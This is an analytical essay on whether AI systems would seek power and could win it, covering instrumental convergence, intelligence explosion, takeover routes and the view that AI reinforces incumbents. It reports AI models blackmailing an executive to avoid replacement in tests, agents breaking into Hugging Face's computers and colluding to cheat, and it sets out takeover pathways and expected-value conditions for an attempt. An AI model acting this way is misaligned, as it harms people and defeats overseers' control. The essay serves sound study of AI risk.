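The bias towards keeping desires arises because keeping them leaves an agent more options. Suppose an agent will later choose between a and b, and could change its desires now so that it would choose a. The only possible result of changing them is a with new desires. If it keeps them, it can choose whichever it prefers of a and b with its old desires. If every preference order over these three results is equally likely, keeping its desires is best with probability 2/3. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute this bias in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*,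 arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

The bias towards more choices is close to what Turner and colleagues found, but Gallow denies that it is a bias towards power or survival. He imagines an agent that can either stop playing a game and live, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Most possible plans begin with a round of roulette, because stopping leaves nothing more to decide. An agent with random desires is therefore much more likely to play than to stop. For a similar reason, such an agent might not want to get rid of people. Other people constantly force us to make decisions, so a world without them could contain fewer choices.

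A bias can also be real but have little practical effect. People who pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't choose either.

Gallow's findings depend heavily on what he lets an agent care about. His agent may have desires about every detail of the world, including how it spends its time, so almost any action could be best. Companies train agents mainly to get results, and an agent that cares about little else would probably find resources useful more often than Gallow's does. On the other hand, companies don't choose those results at random. Gallow concludes that the danger is hard to judge "from the armchair" and that researchers should study what AI systems are likely to desire.

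### Dominance, trade and law

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, thinks people who fear AI takeover confuse intelligence with the desire to dominate. He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that humans have this desire because they evolved as social animals, and that a machine would not acquire it just by becoming intelligent. Turner and colleagues cite them among critics who think such fears come from treating AI systems as if they were human.

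LeCun is right that intelligence and ambition are different things, since many intelligent people are unambitious. But Omohundro's chess robot resists being switched off so that it can keep playing chess, without any desire to dominate. To answer this argument, LeCun also needs to show that engineers can give AI systems goals and limits that make seizing power a bad option. He believes they can, but human evolution does not settle that engineering question.

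Matthew Barnett, one of the founders of Mechanize, grants for the sake of argument that AI systems will have strange goals, but denies that they would therefore fight us. People have different goals from their neighbours, and many are fairly selfish, but they usually get what they want by working, trading and compromising. Violence is expensive and often fails. An AI system that wanted as many paperclips as possible could likewise earn money, buy wire and obey the law.

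Barnett's argument is compatible with the claim that most agents would find power useful. A paperclip company that grows rich gains power-to, and its customers may benefit too. But Barnett rejects the inference that an agent that wants resources will take them by force. Whether he is right depends partly on how strong the agent is compared with everyone else. People obey contracts partly because courts can punish those who don't. An AI system that no court could punish would need another reason, such as valuing the law for its own sake or gaining more from cooperation than from conquest.

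### When power would tempt almost any agent

Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a limited version of instrumental convergence against Thorstad and Gallow. On his definition, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of probabilities of outcomes. If one position lets an agent do everything that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first than the second. If the first extends the agent's options in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it, even if getting there requires some sacrifice or risk.

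Survival usually fits this description. An agent that survives can always do nothing, with roughly the same results as if it had been destroyed, or it can do something else. Free information also fits, because an agent can ignore what it learns. Money, energy and computing power fit less exactly, but they help with a great many goals.

Tarsney concedes that real choices rarely look like this, since taking one option normally means giving up others. He also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power could predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. For example, an agent might face four possible outcomes. In one position, it can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. In another, it can raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving the other three with 1/6 each.

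An agent's goals can determine which of two positions it prefers, even if it faces the same four possible outcomes in both. In the first position, it can rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, with the other three equally likely. If the agent considers three outcomes perfect and one worthless, it will prefer the first position, because ruling out the worthless outcome guarantees a perfect one, while the second position gives it only a 5/6 chance. If it considers one outcome perfect and the rest worthless, it will prefer the second position, which gives it a 1/2 chance of the perfect outcome instead of 1/3. Neither position is more powerful for every agent, so we would have to know something about an agent's goals to predict its choice.

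This problem disappears when an agent could get absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better than that, whatever the agent's goals. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive, so he expects it to tempt most agents that have a good chance of getting it, unless they are already very well off without it or would lose a great deal by seeking it. In a world with many strong competitors, where no agent could hope for such power, he thinks instrumental convergence may be fairly uninformative.

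Barnett has in mind the crowded world, where no single system could defeat everyone else, while MIRI expects a superintelligence that could. They therefore disagree about AI systems' motives partly because they disagree about how powerful those systems would be. A system that could not win has less reason to try, so Carlsmith's premises about motive and success are harder to separate than they look.

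Tarsney acknowledges limits to his argument. His agents always maximise their expected success, and he doesn't argue that real AI systems will have anything like random goals. Developers might reliably give them good goals, or an aversion to seeking power. He also leaves open when one agent's gain in power is another's loss. It needn't be when several friends order a pizza and each would give way to any of the others, because each then has absolute power over the toppings. But he thinks an even chance of the first superintelligence seeking power would be "more than enough to worry about", so his case doesn't depend on showing that it almost certainly would.

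### What AI models have done in tests

Thorstad, Gallow and Tarsney all allow that training might give AI systems goals that keep them from seizing power. Experiments can provide some evidence of how well training has done this so far.

In 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a set of tests on 16 models from several companies. In the best-known scenario, a model had control of the email system at a fictional company. It read emails showing that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used the affair to blackmail him in 96% of runs. GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta did so in 80% of runs, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

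The researchers also varied the scenario and found that some models would do harm either to avoid replacement or because the company's plans conflicted with the goal in their instructions. Some models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical, then did it anyway. Thorstad's conversation with GPT-4o could not test whether a model would do something it had called unethical.

But the researchers had deliberately designed the scenario to leave the models few ways to succeed without doing harm, and Anthropic said that it had not seen such behaviour in real use. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which its output described the situation as real, and in 6.5% of those in which its output described it as a test. This could mean that tests understate the danger. It may also mean that some models were continuing the scenario as if it were fiction.

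*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a paper by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, criticised this kind of work and compared it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Some of the ape researchers had relied on striking anecdotes and seen human intentions in what the animals did. The paper found similar weaknesses in studies of whether AI models scheme against people, including a lack of proper control conditions and too much talk of what models "want". Anthropic's variations on its scenario partly answer this criticism because they show which details change the behaviour, but they don't show that a model had a lasting wish to survive. A high rate of blackmail in one carefully built scenario also can't be used to estimate how often models would do such things elsewhere.

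Later work at Anthropic, *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), examined whether training can remove bad behaviour in general or only in the cases it covers. Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The models' own misconduct then fell almost to zero in a test that placed them in fictional dilemmas, even though giving advice is quite different from facing a dilemma oneself. Training on stories about well-behaved AI systems also helped, as did training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow. Training a model instead on cases similar to the test improved its behaviour on the test but not in separate audits.

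These results give some support to Thorstad's expectation that broad training teaches more than a list of correct answers. They also show how a good score could mislead a developer. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey, of the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of its models, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". He reported that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. So training can carry over to new situations, but developers can't yet count on this, especially when a model has a real chance to take power, because that situation is so unlike its training.

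### Harmful means to a narrow end

In July 2026, OpenAI models intruded on Hugging Face's systems while trying to complete a test.

Turner defines power-seeking as moving to a state from which an agent could do better on average across many goals. Gaining access to another company's computers would normally qualify, and so would charging a phone. The definition is useful for proving theorems but too broad for deciding whether an AI system is trying to take control from people.

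An AI system that breaks into a computer system to finish a test shows that it will cross a boundary to reach its goal. That is dangerous in itself, but it isn't enough to show that the AI wants control for any later purpose. Similarly, a student who breaks into a school office to steal an exam paper has done something seriously wrong, but is not trying to run the school. We would think differently if the student copied the keys, kept using them after the exam, and began reading the head teacher's letters. The comparable signs in an AI system would be taking more access than its task needs, keeping that access when the task is over, or working to stop people from taking it back.

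The blackmail in Anthropic's tests is closer to a bid for power. A threat that makes an executive cancel a decision is an exercise of power over him in Dahl's sense, and the model used one to keep its own position. But it was responding to a single threat to that position in a short fictional scenario.

Narrow goals offer only limited protection, though. The chess robot's goal is about as narrow as a goal can be, but it causes trouble because there is always more chess to play. Fetching milk is safer mainly because the job is soon done and extra power would hardly help. Companies are now giving agents longer and more open-ended work, and a goal such as keeping a business growing has no natural end. In such a job, an agent that will break rules to finish a test might have reason to gather resources for years and keep people from interfering. The experiments and the intrusion are evidence of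 a willingness to break rules, but much weaker evidence that any system would carry out a plan for years or keep the same goal from one task to the next.

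## Could AI systems that sought power win it?

AI systems that break rules to finish a task can do a lot of damage, but taking over would require much more. They would have to overcome governments, armies and companies, along with any AI systems working for them, and then keep people from regaining control. A system with a lead large enough to do this would have a decisive strategic advantage.

Whether a lead is large enough depends on the rivals. A modern destroyer could have beaten any fleet of 1800 while its fuel lasted, but it has no such advantage over today's navies. A lead in one weapon may also achieve less than people expect. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and the Soviet Union still took control of Eastern Europe. A small group of people who commanded the best AI could also gain a decisive strategic advantage, probably in much the same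 way as an AI system would.

### How one system could pull ahead

The usual account starts with AI research. In 1966 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". People now usually call the process recursive self-improvement. It could begin before any machine beats people at everything, once a company has AI systems that speed up the work of its own researchers.

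Fast progress makes a short lead more valuable. Suppose one company is six months ahead of another. Its systems would be about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's if the ability of both companies' systems doubled every year, and 64 times as capable if it doubled every month. Ability isn't a single number, but the example shows why people who expect an intelligence explosion often expect a single winner. MIRI thinks AI with the full range of human abilities would probably soon lead to superintelligence, which would surpass people in military matters as well as in science and business.

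### Would the growth last?

Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that this kind of growth would be so unusual that only very strong evidence could justify expecting it. In a model by Nick Bostrom, for example, intelligence doubles in the first 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level by 17.9 months, and heads towards infinity as 18 months approaches. By comparison, something that doubles every two years takes 20 years to grow a thousandfold.

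The growth would also have to continue, and fast growth often stops. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a model from 1960 implied that it would become infinite by 2026. But in 2019 the United Nations projected that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Thorstad also expects AI research to become harder as it goes on. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first and those that remain are warier and live deeper. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research led to more than 40 new drugs approved in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to fewer than one. Computer chips improved at a steady rate between 1971 and 2014 only because companies put far more money and people into chip research as its productivity fell eighteenfold.

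AI research may differ from these examples because a better AI system, unlike a new drug, can do some of the work of finding the next one. Even if ideas get harder to find, the supply of researchers may grow faster than the difficulty does. Progress speeds up if each improvement adds more research capacity than the next one requires, and slows down if it adds less.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, tried to measure which of these is happening. He asked whether AI progress could keep accelerating even if a company never bought another chip or hired another researcher. In his model, this depends on capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, which is the amount of research that AI does on those tasks with each unit of computing power. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people slow progress,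 and if only capability improves, the company has to spread the same computers over more tasks.

Tadepalli calculates a return for each, which is the number of times it doubles when the total amount of research done so far doubles. The smaller return, r, sets the long-run pace:

Change in the growth rate for each extra 1% of research = (r − 1)%

Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, so r is 1.07. Each extra 1% of research then raises the growth rate by 0.07%, and progress slowly accelerates. If r were 0.9, each extra 1% would lower the growth rate by 0.1%, and there would be no explosion. That is consistent with the data, since the plausible range for efficiency runs from 0.45 to 2.52. When he ran simulations across the uncertainty in all his estimates, an explosion occurred in 49% of them. The share was 85% in the fifth of simulations with the fastest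 efficiency progress and zero in the fifth with the slowest.

These results make it hard to agree with Thorstad that the falsity of the hypothesis "should be uncontroversial". But Tadepalli assumes that the returns stay the same as AI advances, and Thorstad's example of population growth gives reason to doubt this. Tadepalli also leaves out the computing power that companies need to train new models and run experiments, and a shortage of it could stop an explosion that his model allows.

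The time needed to build each generation of AI also matters. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) proves that ability becomes infinite by some date only if all the generations together take a finite time to build and their total gain is unlimited. If the first generation takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many generations fit into four years. If training always takes at least a week, only a limited number of generations fit into any finite period, so ability stays finite however large each gain is.

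A decisive strategic advantage doesn't require infinite ability, because a burst of progress that lasted a year and then stopped could be enough if rivals fell too far behind to catch up. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a reply to philosophers such as Thorstad, treats the most extreme scenarios as highly improbable but takes seriously the possibility that self-improvement will quickly produce dangerous new capabilities.

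### What AI could do by late 2026

Recent results give direct evidence of how much research AI can do. The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026) that OpenAI's AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard certain logic problems are for computers, in October 2026. Anthropic published its own refutation the same month in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and one of its models had found the central algorithm without human input. AI has also become very good at writing software. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how Claude translated a program of about 535,000 lines into another programming language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly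 able to help build its successors.

AI did worse at ordinary research work. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), it reported that no model met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. Against that standard, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt. They had trouble picking out the most important findings and preferred their own work to better work by people.

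Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) reported a similar failure in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research and write papers about it, and expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the papers. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between how well AI performs on tasks that are easy to check and how well it performs on tasks that are hard to check.

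A computer can often check whether a mathematical proof is valid, so an AI system can try thousands of ideas and keep the one that works. Much AI research can also be scored, for example by how fast a program runs or how well a model does on a test, and AI may speed that work up enormously. But no program can check whether a research question was worth asking, and if the rest of AI research depends on good judgement about what to try next, people could remain a bottleneck.

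This is also a reason to be careful with Tadepalli's high estimate for capability. The estimate relies on measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, of the length of tasks that models can complete half the time. Length here means the time a skilled person would need, and for the best models it has doubled every four to seven months. But METR's tasks have definite solutions, so the measurements may be weak evidence about open-ended research. Still, 82% of a professional standard is not a low score, and models have improved so quickly that these failures may not last.

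### From capability to power

Even a very capable AI system would not necessarily be powerful. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to change a great deal. But they see it as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they think this won't require drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They offer this as their median forecast and don't try to predict what comes after it.

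Narayanan and Kapoor separate intelligence from power, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment". People today have far more power than people in the Stone Age because of better technology, not better brains. AI is another technology that people can use, so Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with people who use AI. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than such people.

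Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to spread slowly. After researchers invent a method, companies have to turn it into products, and then people and organisations have to change how they work. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the largest economic and social effects to take decades, as happened with earlier technologies of this kind, and adoption to be especially slow where mistakes could kill people.

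Narayanan and Kapoor's third argument is that control does not rest on alignment alone. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they point out that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. A company's AI might become ten times better at planning and still have no authority to sign a contract. They expect more and more human work to consist of controlling AI. They consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss, because the true risk may be zero. They want society to become resilient, so that it can limit the damage from failures and recover, rather than try to prevent every failure.

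This argument works better for some limits than for others. Greater intelligence doesn't give a system legal authority, but it could help the system steal a password. Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote that the risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's computers during a test, before anyone had deployed them for customers.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply to the original essay, grants that adoption may be slow but objects that this reflects the institutions adopting AI and is little evidence of what the technology is like or what it will do in fifty years. A slow change can still be unlike any earlier one. All earlier technologies helped people act on their own ideas, whereas AI can produce the ideas and act on them.

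The reply also rejects the idea that intelligence is separate from power. The most powerful people are usually not the most intelligent, but they hire intelligent people, and governments that wanted atomic bombs hired physicists. An AI system could also hire people, or use other AI systems. The reply calls the claim that people with AI can match AI alone "approximately true by construction", because any improvement in AI then counts as an improvement in people. The chess champion Garry Kasparov argued for years that a person and a computer together would beat the strongest computer alone, but the reply says the human partner had become useless by about 2013.

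Narayanan and Kapoor accept this about chess, where speed matters a great deal. They think that in many other fields chance limits how well anyone can do, and that people are already close to that limit. Forecasting is a good test, because no amount of intelligence can remove chance from world events. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Ben Wilson (2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting systems. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, after leading by 20 points in spring 2025. If people are near the limit, AI should now stop at about their level, so a clear AI lead over the next year or two would show that people were not near it.

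In their November 2026 restatement, Kapoor and colleagues expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they want to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. They still think society will change only as fast as people and organisations do. If AI discovers drugs faster, for example, clinical trials will still take years. But they want to ease such bottlenecks, and they ask whether drug testing could be made faster and more efficient.

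The protection that bottlenecks offer is less secure than it first appears, because the rules and habits that limit what a misaligned system could do also slow AI's benefits, which gives people good reasons to remove many of them. Kapoor and colleagues hope to reform institutions without losing this protection. Whether that succeeds depends on which limits people remove and whether they put other safeguards in their place.

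### One AI system or many

Matthew Barnett, who expects AI systems to trade rather than fight, also doubts that any one of them could defeat everyone else. He notes that a few countries, companies and individuals today have far more wealth or power than the rest, but a single one rarely has more than 80% of the total. If power among AI systems follows the same pattern, each will face many strong competitors.

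Recent events give this some support. OpenAI and Anthropic published refutations of the same famous hypothesis within one month, which we would not expect if either company were far ahead. But both could still be at an early stage of an explosion. Barnett also compares only people and the organisations they run, none of which is vastly more intelligent than the others. If we compare species instead, humans have nearly all the power.

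AI systems might also act together. Barnett replies that companies will train their systems differently, and that even copies of one model may have different aims, just as two people with identical values might each want money for themselves. He expects AI systems to gradually become better at coordinating, so people would see the danger growing and could respond. But Joe Carlsmith is less hopeful about preventing a coalition of different AI systems from gaining a decisive strategic advantage than about preventing a single system from gaining one.

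The events of summer 2026 are evidence against Barnett's argument about copies. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, describe swarms of OpenAI's agents that worked together to cheat on tasks and gain access to computers and the internet. The agents debated and chose leaders, and some sacrificed themselves for the group. Amodei, whose company competes with OpenAI, wrote that they had acted as a "fanatically devoted collective". But these agents all came from one company, so their behavior is much weaker evidence that systems from rival companies would join forces against people.

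Competition among AI systems might not leave people in charge. If a hundred AI systems shared nearly all the world's wealth and weapons, none would have a decisive strategic advantage over the others, but people could still be helpless. Barnett accepts that people might become relatively powerless in such a world, but he expects them to keep many of their legal rights and much of their property because its laws would develop from ours.

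### When people hand over the controls

An AI system would not need to seize control that people had already given it. *Takeover Not Required* (2025), published by MIRI in a series whose essays represent only their individual authors' views, describes two hypothetical investment firms whose AI systems trade shares better than any person. One firm has staff check every recommendation before acting on it. The other follows its AI without checking, makes far more trades and earns much more money. If the same thing happens in other industries, competition will reward the firms that check least. The most capable AI system in the world would then probably be running much of the economy before anyone knew that it was dangerous.

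People could still switch AI off in principle, but doing so would do more harm every year. Suppose a hospital adopts AI and goes from saving 100 lives a week to saving 200. Removing the AI would no longer feel like a return to normal, because 100 more people would die each week. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting off the nation's electricity for two minutes in his honour. Critics said this would cost tens of millions of dollars and put lives at risk, so President Hoover asked people to dim their lights voluntarily instead. The essay calls a quick worldwide response to a dangerous AI "realistically impossible".

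People can accept enormous disruption when they see a danger clearly. The United States grounded its civil aircraft within hours on 11 September 2001, and in spring 2020 many governments closed large parts of their economies within weeks. But the 2001 attacks were obvious to everyone, whereas experts might disagree about whether an AI system was dangerous, and the system itself might help to mislead them.

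People can also depend on something without being ruled by it. Modern cities depend on electricity, but the grid has no aims and doesn't hold power over anyone. If an AI system ran the grid and only did its job, it would be a tool that people couldn't do without. It would hold power if it used its position to get something, such as its own continued operation, and nobody could overrule it.

The armed forces would be the hardest thing for AI systems to gain control of. Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, describes three ways AI could overcome them: take over their weapons, build its own, or persuade or threaten them into not fighting. He has commanded a company in the US military and was responsible for about $400 million of equipment, including attack helicopters and drones. He writes that a swarm of AI agents could have disabled almost none of it, even if they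 controlled the internet and the power grid. People operate most such equipment, and it generally isn't connected to the internet.

Steckler doubts that this will change quickly. The US military has more than two million troops and about 750 bases abroad. Some of its cavalry still rode horses in the 1940s, and it used 8-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command system until 2019. He thinks a takeover is improbable because it would need so many unlikely changes, and that the world would become more alert to AI risks as those changes happened.

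His argument is strong against a takeover by anything like today's systems. It is weaker over a longer period, because a military that feared losing to a rival might adopt AI much faster than it replaced its horses. Steckler quotes Ajeya Cotra, who investigated the attack on Hugging Face, as suggesting that a swarm of agents might first gain control of an AI company and of the systems it builds next. If governments and armies came to depend on those systems without knowing who controlled them, the agents could then seize military power.

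### When an attempt would be worth making

A system with some chance of winning might still decide not to try. Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024) sets out the conditions under which a takeover attempt would be rational for an AI system. The system must be able to plan, carry out its plans and recognise takeover as an option. It must also care about results in the world over a long enough period for a takeover to help. A system that only wants to bring someone coffee in the next five minutes would gain nothing from a takeover that takes a month.

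Finally, the attempt must be better than the alternatives. If we ignore any objection the system has to the methods it would need, such as lying or killing, the condition is:

p × (value of success) + (1 − p) × (value of failure) > value of cooperating

Here p is the system's estimate of its chance of success. Suppose it gives success a value of 1, failure 0 and cooperation 0.3. The left side then equals p, so an attempt is worthwhile only if p exceeds 0.3. A system that estimates its chance at 20% would do better to cooperate.

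People can change these numbers. If they treat AI systems well enough to raise the value of cooperating to 0.6, an attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 60%. If they instead lower the value of failure to −1, and cooperation is still worth 0.3, the chance must exceed 65%. The required chance can also fall. A system that expects its developers to replace it next week might value cooperation at only 0.05, and then a 6% chance of success would be enough.

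Training might also give a system strong objections to certain methods. If it would refuse to lie or hack, and those are the only ways to win, it won't try. But if there are many ways to win, it may find one that its training didn't rule out. Carlsmith thinks the classic argument for AI takeover relies heavily on assuming that AI systems could win easily and in many ways. When a system's chance of success is close to 1, the penalty for failing hardly matters, and even a slight preference for ruling the world is enough to make it try. When the chance is much lower, we need to know a lot more about what the system wants and what it could get by cooperating to predict whether it would try.

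All of this assumes that the system judges its chances fairly well, but Taylor (2026) argues in *Misguided power-seeking* that real models may not. AI abilities are uneven, and a model might be excellent at hacking but poor at judging whether an attack helps a larger plan. Training could also give it a habit of seeking power even when power serves no further goal. Such a model could succeed at the dangerous steps of a plan that has no plausible chance of working as a whole.

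In the example above, a system whose real chance of winning is 1% should cooperate. If it wrongly believes the chance is 40%, it will attack, and it could shut down hospitals or power stations before it fails. Taylor expects this danger to arrive before that of a well-judged takeover, and recommends paying more attention to limiting what models can do. Making cooperation more attractive does little to deter a system that badly overestimates its chances.

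### How strong AI would have to be

A failed attempt by AI to take power might kill many people without permanently disempowering anyone. Bales found that the most radical permanent losses of human power require extremely strong AI.

An AI system might seek to control people to use their labour or to stop them interfering. A weak system could not do this, and a very strong one might not need to, because it could do the work better itself and would have little to fear from them. The argument is therefore strongest for systems in between, in what Bales calls the "Goldilocks zone". AI might pass through this zone as it improves, but the zone may not exist, since any system strong enough to control humanity may also be too strong to gain much from doing so.

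People could also lose power because an AI system wanted the resources they live on, even if they were no threat or use to it. But the system would have to be able to take almost everything and have goals that no amount of resources would satisfy. Even then, people might deter it if they had destructive weapons that could survive a first attack. The system might then prefer to leave them the Earth and use the rest of the galaxy. Bales considers the arguments for expecting AI to have such abilities and goals speculative, and he guesses that AI won't seek power insatiably.

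He wrote that in 2024, and AI is far more capable now. METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples left out of the public version gave METR the impression that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

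AI companies are working hard to remove the limits on capability that METR was relying on. In September 2026, Amodei warned of a more capable swarm that would take over the internet with a botnet, a network of secretly hijacked computers that an attacker can command together. He expected it to be hard to get rid of. A botnet would not give the agents Steckler's helicopters, but people would have to organise their response without being able to trust their own computers. Amodei thinks slowing down could add a year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability, and that using this time for alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

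## The view that AI changes the tools of power and not its holders

The reinforcement view focuses on the organisations that buy and run AI, and predicts that the technology will mainly strengthen those who already hold power. The case for AI takeover instead treats AI systems as possible rivals to governments and companies. Researchers were already testing the reinforcement view in the 1970s, when they studied the use of computers in American city halls.

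### Computers in city hall

City governments were then buying computers to keep accounts, collect taxes and analyse their populations. Reformers hoped that computers would make government more rational, and scholars disagreed about who would gain influence. Kraemer and Dutton (1979), in *The Interests Served by Technological Reform*, tested five predictions against evidence from 42 US cities: that computers would favour professional managers, technical experts, elected politicians, all three groups at once, or whoever already ran the city.

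The researchers interviewed officials, wrote a case history of each city, and judged whether computing had raised or lowered the influence of each kind of official. Planners, who were the technical experts, gained influence in 27% of the cities. Managers also gained influence in 27%, mayors in 19% and department heads in 18%. Elected councils lost influence in 20% of the cities and gained it in 5%.

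When one kind of official gained in a city, the others were no more likely to gain, so these figures do not show that officials shared the benefits. Kraemer and Dutton found a clearer pattern when they took account of each city's form of government. Computing tended to help the mayor in cities run by a strong mayor, and the manager in cities where the council had hired a professional manager to run them. In larger cities, whose departments had more independence, influence tended to move towards planners and departments.

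In *Computers and Politics* (1982), James Danziger, William Dutton, Rob Kling and Kenneth Kraemer described how computers in city government reinforced the power of those who already held it. They called this "reinforcement politics" and computing a "conservative technology", as Agre recounts in *Real-Time Politics* (2002). It happened because the people who controlled a city also controlled which computers it bought and what it used them for, not because of anything in the machines themselves. The book therefore proposed giving the public more say in those decisions.

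The effects were modest, partly because officials did not use computers much. Each kind of official made general use of the city's data banks in only about 10% of cities. Kraemer and Dutton also relied on investigators' judgements at a single point in time. They compared officials only with one another, so their results can't show whether city hall gained power over residents.

In *The Political Character of Computerization in Service Organizations*, Kraemer and Kling (1985) surveyed more than 700 local governments about what they used computers for, and about 80% replied. Of 264 known uses of computers in local government, 19% gave residents a direct service without exerting much control over them, as a library system does. But only about 12% of the systems that governments had chosen were of this kind. Governments had mostly automated what they already did. Almost all had computerised their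 accounting and tax collection, and 72% of cities had at least one police system.

Kraemer and John Leslie King reviewed the later research in *Information Technology and Administrative Reform* (2003) and reached the same conclusion. They argue that people who expect computers to reform government wrongly assume that its leaders want reform. They cite research on middle managers, whose jobs many people had expected computers to eliminate. The effect depended on who controlled decisions about computing. When middle managers were in control, they tended to use it to increase their own numbers, while top managers tended to use it to cut middle managers when they were in control, especially if money was short.

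### Strengthening the forces already at work

Agre, who studied the internet's role in politics, thought the reinforcement view was close to the truth but too simple. In his view, people use a new technology to pursue goals their institutions have already given them. The internet therefore amplifies existing forces, which may pull in different directions, but changes nothing by itself.

Agre used American elections as one example. Cheaper research into public opinion helps both parties compete for voters in the middle, which should make elections closer. It also helps a party that draws the electoral districts to create safe seats, which makes elections less competitive. Agre thought the second effect had far outweighed the first in most congressional districts. Nobody could have worked that out from the technology without also knowing who drew the districts.

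The reinforcement view predicts that the basic distribution of power will stay the same, whereas Agre left this open. If a technology amplifies two opposing forces, the compromise between them may break down. An institution may then collapse, split or lose its work to a rival. The amplified force can also come from people who are not in power. For example, Lee Felsenstein, a Berkeley activist and engineer who was arguably one of the inventors of the personal computer, wanted to help volunteers who were burning out from keeping track of events for political movements.

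Agre's version explains the findings from city halls equally well, since mayors and managers were the strongest forces there. But it does not imply that incumbents will still be the strongest once a technology has amplified everyone else's efforts too.

### The argument applied to AI

For AI, the reinforcement view rests on three premises and a conclusion:

1. Organisations own and run AI systems, so the systems act on their behalf.
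2. Turning AI into power takes money, data, legal authority and force, and incumbents have most of these.
3. Incumbents choose which AI systems to build and what to use them for.
4. So incumbents get most of the gains and stay in power.

A dispute over rent illustrates the argument. A tenant with a chatbot can write a better letter of complaint. The landlord, a large company, can use AI to search the records of thousands of tenants, set rents and prepare court papers. Both have access to AI, but the landlord has far more to combine it with, including those records and the right to ask a court to evict anyone who doesn't pay.

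Even if incumbents benefit most from AI, it does not follow that they will stay in power, because their lead over rivals can still shrink. Suppose AI raises the strength of a ruler's forces from 100 to 150 and a rebel movement's from 10 to 40. The ruler receives 50 of the 80 points gained, but the ruler's lead falls from ten to one to less than four to one.

### What present critics of takeover talk actually claim

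Several writers who think fear of superintelligence is misplaced seem to hold the reinforcement view, but few accept all of it.

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares models such as ChatGPT with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use what others know. It objects to thinking of the models as intelligent agents. A language model sums up a vast body of text in a form that people can search and rearrange, much as a market price sums up the decisions of many buyers and sellers. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application indirectly draws on thousands of earlier applicants.

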